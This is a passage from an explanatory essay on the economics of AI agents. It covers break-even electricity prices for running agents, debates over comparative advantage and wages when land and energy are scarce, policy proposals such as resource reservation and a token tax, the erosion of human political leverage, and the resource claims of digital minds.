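Another weakness is that the model has no explicit limit on energy or land. Ten doublings in 15 years would multiply output by about 1,000, and electricity use would rise with it unless energy per unit of output fell just as fast. The model also assumes that computer prices keep falling steadily, which the current memory shortage calls into question. A separate projection that Hanson cites put the start of this rapid growth around 2025, with large uncertainty, but the world economy still takes decades to double.

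Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz include the scarce resources that Hanson leaves out. According to Darden School of Business's summary of their paper, they consider two futures, one in which the richest people enhance their own intelligence and one in which machines become independent of people. In both, ordinary people lose the competition for scarce resources and eventually fall below subsistence. Long before anyone starved, high housing and energy prices could shrink the population by leading people to have fewer children.

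### The point at which companies stop adding agents

The same mechanism works with today's agents and prices. A company adds agents until the last one earns only what its hardware and electricity cost:

**daily earnings = daily hardware cost + kWh per day × price per kWh**

Hausfather's agents drew an average of 125 watts, or 3 kWh a day. An AI data centre costs about $45,000 per kilowatt, so 125 watts of capacity costs $5,625. Spread over five years, that is about $3.10 a day. At 16.8 cents per kWh, a typical US household price, the electricity adds 50 cents, for a total of about $3.60 a day.

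An agent that earns $10 a day has $6.90 left after paying for its hardware. If it uses 3 kWh of electricity a day, its owner could pay up to $2.30 per kWh, about 14 times the household price, and still break even. The actual price depends on the competition for electricity and on how much the grid can supply.

Suppose the first 10 million agents can each earn $10 a day, and every tenfold increase in their number halves the earnings per agent because agents do the most valuable work first. These invented figures illustrate how the outcome depends on supply.

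| Agents | Average draw | Earnings per agent per day | Highest affordable price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.25 GW | $10 | $2.30 |
| 100 million | 12.5 GW | $5 | $0.64 |
| 300 million | 38 GW | $3.60 | $0.17 |

If power companies can build new plants at a cost of 16.8 cents per kWh, the number of agents grows to about 300 million and the price doesn't change. If the agents can't get more than 12.5 gigawatts, their number stops at 100 million and competition among their owners pushes the price to 64 cents. Households that buy from the same market also pay that price, unless regulators protect them. At 64 cents, an average US household would pay about $6,700 a year for electricity instead of $1,800.

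Such a price would probably not last. Rooftop solar panels with batteries can supply electricity for much less than 64 cents per kWh in most places, so households and companies would quickly install them. A high price could persist where land, permits or grid connections limited new supply, or for the few years it takes to build that supply.

Cheaper chips would make an electricity shortage worse for households. If hardware costs halved while the agents' electricity supply stayed at 12.5 gigawatts, each owner would have another $1.54 a day to bid for power, and the electricity price could rise from 64 cents to about $1.15. When chips are scarce instead, as in 2026, chip and memory makers collect most of the surplus, and buyers of phones and computers pay more. When nothing is scarce, competition among agents passes the surplus to customers as lower prices.

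The calculation assumes that the hardware is always busy. If agents used only 60% of its capacity on average, hardware would cost about $5.10 a day, and an agent that earned $10 could pay up to $1.60 per kWh, still nearly ten times the household price. Interest on the investment would lower this maximum further.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Many economists doubt that agents would leave people without well-paid work, because of comparative advantage. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, explains it with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. The investor still hires a secretary, because an hour of investing pays far more than an hour of typing. People can therefore earn a living from work that another person or a machine could do better.

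For AI, computing power takes the place of the investor's limited time. In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The computing goes to engineering, and patients see the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

But the doctor's pay depends on the value of computing. By Smith's numbers, replacing an hour of the doctor's work would take a fifth of a gigaflop. That much computing is worth $400 in engineering, so nobody would use it to replace $200 of medical work. If computing became so plentiful that an extra gigaflop was worth only $50 in any use, replacing that hour would cost $10. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine and would still have a job, but no hospital would pay much more than $10 an hour for it.

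Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection in general terms. The principle shows that people gain from specialising and trading, but it doesn't guarantee them a minimum income. Korinek gave the same answer in an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, saying that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them without enough to live on.

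Smith's reply is that computing never becomes cheap in this sense, since more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. A model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo partly supports him. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing can eventually do every kind of valuable work. Wages then settle at

**wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker**

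In the long run this wage stops growing but stays positive, while output keeps rising with the amount of computing. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero, even if nobody's pay does. Some workers could keep their present jobs indefinitely, because the computing needed to replace them would be more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of the work people do now "may never be automated", because growth doesn't depend on it.

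Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed. He argues that a representative group of workers could always move to a separate zone without AI and produce as much as before. If the wider economy makes the best use of everyone, their work in it must be worth at least that much.

This proof works because the model contains only labour and computing. Real workers who moved to a separate zone would also need farmland, energy and minerals. They could produce as much as before only if they owned enough of these resources or could still afford to buy them. In the example with 1,000 people, wages fell by half as soon as the machines arrived, because everyone needed the same fixed land. Restrepo and Barnett reach different conclusions about wages largely because Barnett includes a fixed resource.

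Barnett's version shows how large the effect might be. If land receives a share c of all income and its supply is fixed, multiplying labour and capital by m changes wages by a factor of

**m^(−c)**

With a land share of 10%, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital lowers wages by 37%. To offset that fall, better technology would have to raise productivity by 58%, which takes about 23 years at 2% a year. With a million times as much labour and capital, wages fall by 75%, and productivity would have to quadruple to offset the fall.

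Barnett accepts that AI could speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years. But innovation can't continue at a steady pace forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the scarcity of land and energy determines what people earn. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, and the argument about physical limits supports the 100-year estimate much better than the 20-year one.

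In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith writes that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI that doesn't limit them. Computing power meets that condition, but energy doesn't, because people need it too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't save them once their owners had better uses for urban land and their own time. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. He thinks the cost of chip factories, which has roughly doubled every four years, may limit AI more than energy does, in which case people could do well without such a law.

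Scarce electricity hurts people if they need more of it than the agents that could replace them. Suppose an agent that uses 3 kWh a day could do one person's entire job. Employers would pay a person no more than the agent costs, about $3.60 a day. If the price of electricity rose tenfold to $1.68 per kWh, the agent would cost $8.10 a day and the person's pay could rise to match. But the average US household's electricity bill would rise from about $5 a day to $48.

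Under the same assumptions, a frugal agent leaves more electricity for everyone else than a hungry one, but it is worse for wages because it makes workers cheaper to replace. An agent that needed ten times the hardware and electricity would cost about $36 a day, so people could ask for ten times as much pay.

People keep a stronger position as long as there are jobs that agents can't do. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), human work consists of many small tasks of varying complexity, and machines become able to do ever more complex ones. If there are always enough very complex tasks left, capital makes the people who do them more productive, and their wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse near the end of the transition, when people start competing with machines instead of doing tasks machines can't. Wages might be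 rising midway through the transition in both cases.

Trammell and Korinek, who review the research on AI and growth, conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on how output responds when all inputs grow together, how important natural resources are, and what kind of work new technology helps with. They are more confident that full automation of production would lower labour's share of income.

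### Ownership, taxes and reserved resources

Barnett stresses that people with low wages could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity. In the example with 1,000 people, machines that did the work of four people lowered total wages by 250 units but raised rent by 500. A 25% tax on rent would replace all the lost wages. With machines twice as productive, a 19% tax would be enough, because rents grow faster than wages fall.

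A tax on land rent can't reduce the amount of land, but a tax on chips or power plants would lead investors to build fewer of them, and shortages could last longer. Governments would need to work out how much of a data-centre owner's profit comes from a scarce site or grid connection and how much pays for useful equipment.

The alternative is for people to own the scarce resources and the agents directly. Korinek mentions broad ownership of capital as an option in his interview with Pethokoukis, and Hanson's optimistic result depends on it. But people spend part of their income, and an owner who reinvests less than others owns a shrinking share. Suppose most capital grows by 45% a year, while one family spends enough that its capital grows by only 40%. After 20 years, the family is more than 800 times as rich, but its share of all capital has halved. The smaller share hardly matters for buying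 goods that factories can make in any quantity, but it limits how much land the family can afford, because the family bids for land against everyone else.

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek names three policies for the long run:

- **Subsistence income:** regular payments that cover what people need to live.
- **Human reservation:** restricted property rights to scarce resources, set aside for people.
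- **Steering progress:** intervention to change which technologies companies develop.

A subsistence income has to rise with the price of scarce goods. $150 a month pays for an average US household's electricity at 16.8 cents per kWh, but only about a quarter of it at 64 cents. A reservation would protect the household from the price by giving it a right to a fixed quantity of electricity.

Restrictions are necessary because people may want to sell their rights. Someone who sells a permanent right to 10 kWh a day gets one payment and then has to buy electricity at whatever price agents are willing to pay. If people may sell only the current year's surplus, they get the high price for it and keep the right. The drawback is that they can't sell a right they will never need.

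Reserving electricity for people would be less contentious if supply grew. The world used almost 10 kWh of electricity per person per day in 2025. Reserving that amount for people would leave agents nothing if supply stayed fixed, but would take a tenth of the total if supply grew tenfold.

In a newer proposal, *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend taxing the agents' work through a surcharge on the tokens that customers buy. At a 10% rate, a customer who spends $1 on tokens would pay another 10 cents. The country where people use the tokens would collect the money, even if the data centre is abroad. That could help poorer countries, which own few AI companies. Korinek told Pethokoukis that such countries are especially vulnerable because cheap labour is their main advantage in trade.

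The token tax would raise little at first. If consumers spent $100 billion a year on tokens, a 10% tax would raise $10 billion, or slightly more than a dollar per person on Earth. It would also do little to limit resource use, because Irwin and colleagues want to exempt tokens that businesses buy to make other products, and businesses are likely to run most agents. A tax on electricity or scarce land would apply to those agents too.

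### Could these protections erode?

All of these policies need governments that keep acting for people who no longer contribute much to the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can't be taken for granted, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, leaders lose a reason to pay attention to what people want.

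The effects could reinforce one another. When wages fall, people buy less, so companies produce more for other companies and for machines. Governments also collect less tax from workers and depend more on AI companies, which gain influence over tax law. A court can still enforce a person's right to land or electricity, but a legislature can change that right.

Irwin and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore neglect their citizens. They exaggerate when they write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, two of their examples. Gulf governments share a good deal of oil money with their citizens but give them little political power. The comparison suggests that people without economic leverage can live comfortably, but only as long as decisions they don't control allow it.

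Retired people are evidence on the other side, since many democracies carefully protect their pensions even though they do little paid work. But pensioners have the support of people the economy needs, including working relatives and former colleagues who expect to retire one day. Smith does expect governments to limit AI's use of energy long before people starve, but also mentions cases in which governments failed to protect people. For example, growing cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

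Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't measure its strength. If they are right, the order of events matters, because voters who still earn most of a country's income could more easily pass a land tax or secure rights to electricity than voters who already depend on public payments.

### Digital minds with claims of their own

The theories discussed so far treat AI agents only as competitors for resources that people need. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machines whose own welfare matters morally. Nobody knows whether today's agents have experiences, but if future agents did, they might have strong moral claims to the same resources.

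According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for digital minds that could turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people. Suppose a kilowatt-hour gave a digital mind ten times as much well-being as it gave a person. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would give all the electricity to digital minds. Someone who believed that every person has a right to a decent life would first set aside what people need, and then might give most of the rest to digital minds.

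*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper mixes up two claims: that one digital mind might benefit more from a resource than one person does, and that a huge number of ordinary digital minds might together outweigh people. The second claim depends on how many minds someone chooses to create. If every mind had a right to the same ration of electricity, anyone who could copy minds could multiply the rations by making copies, so an equal right to resources would need a limit on copying.
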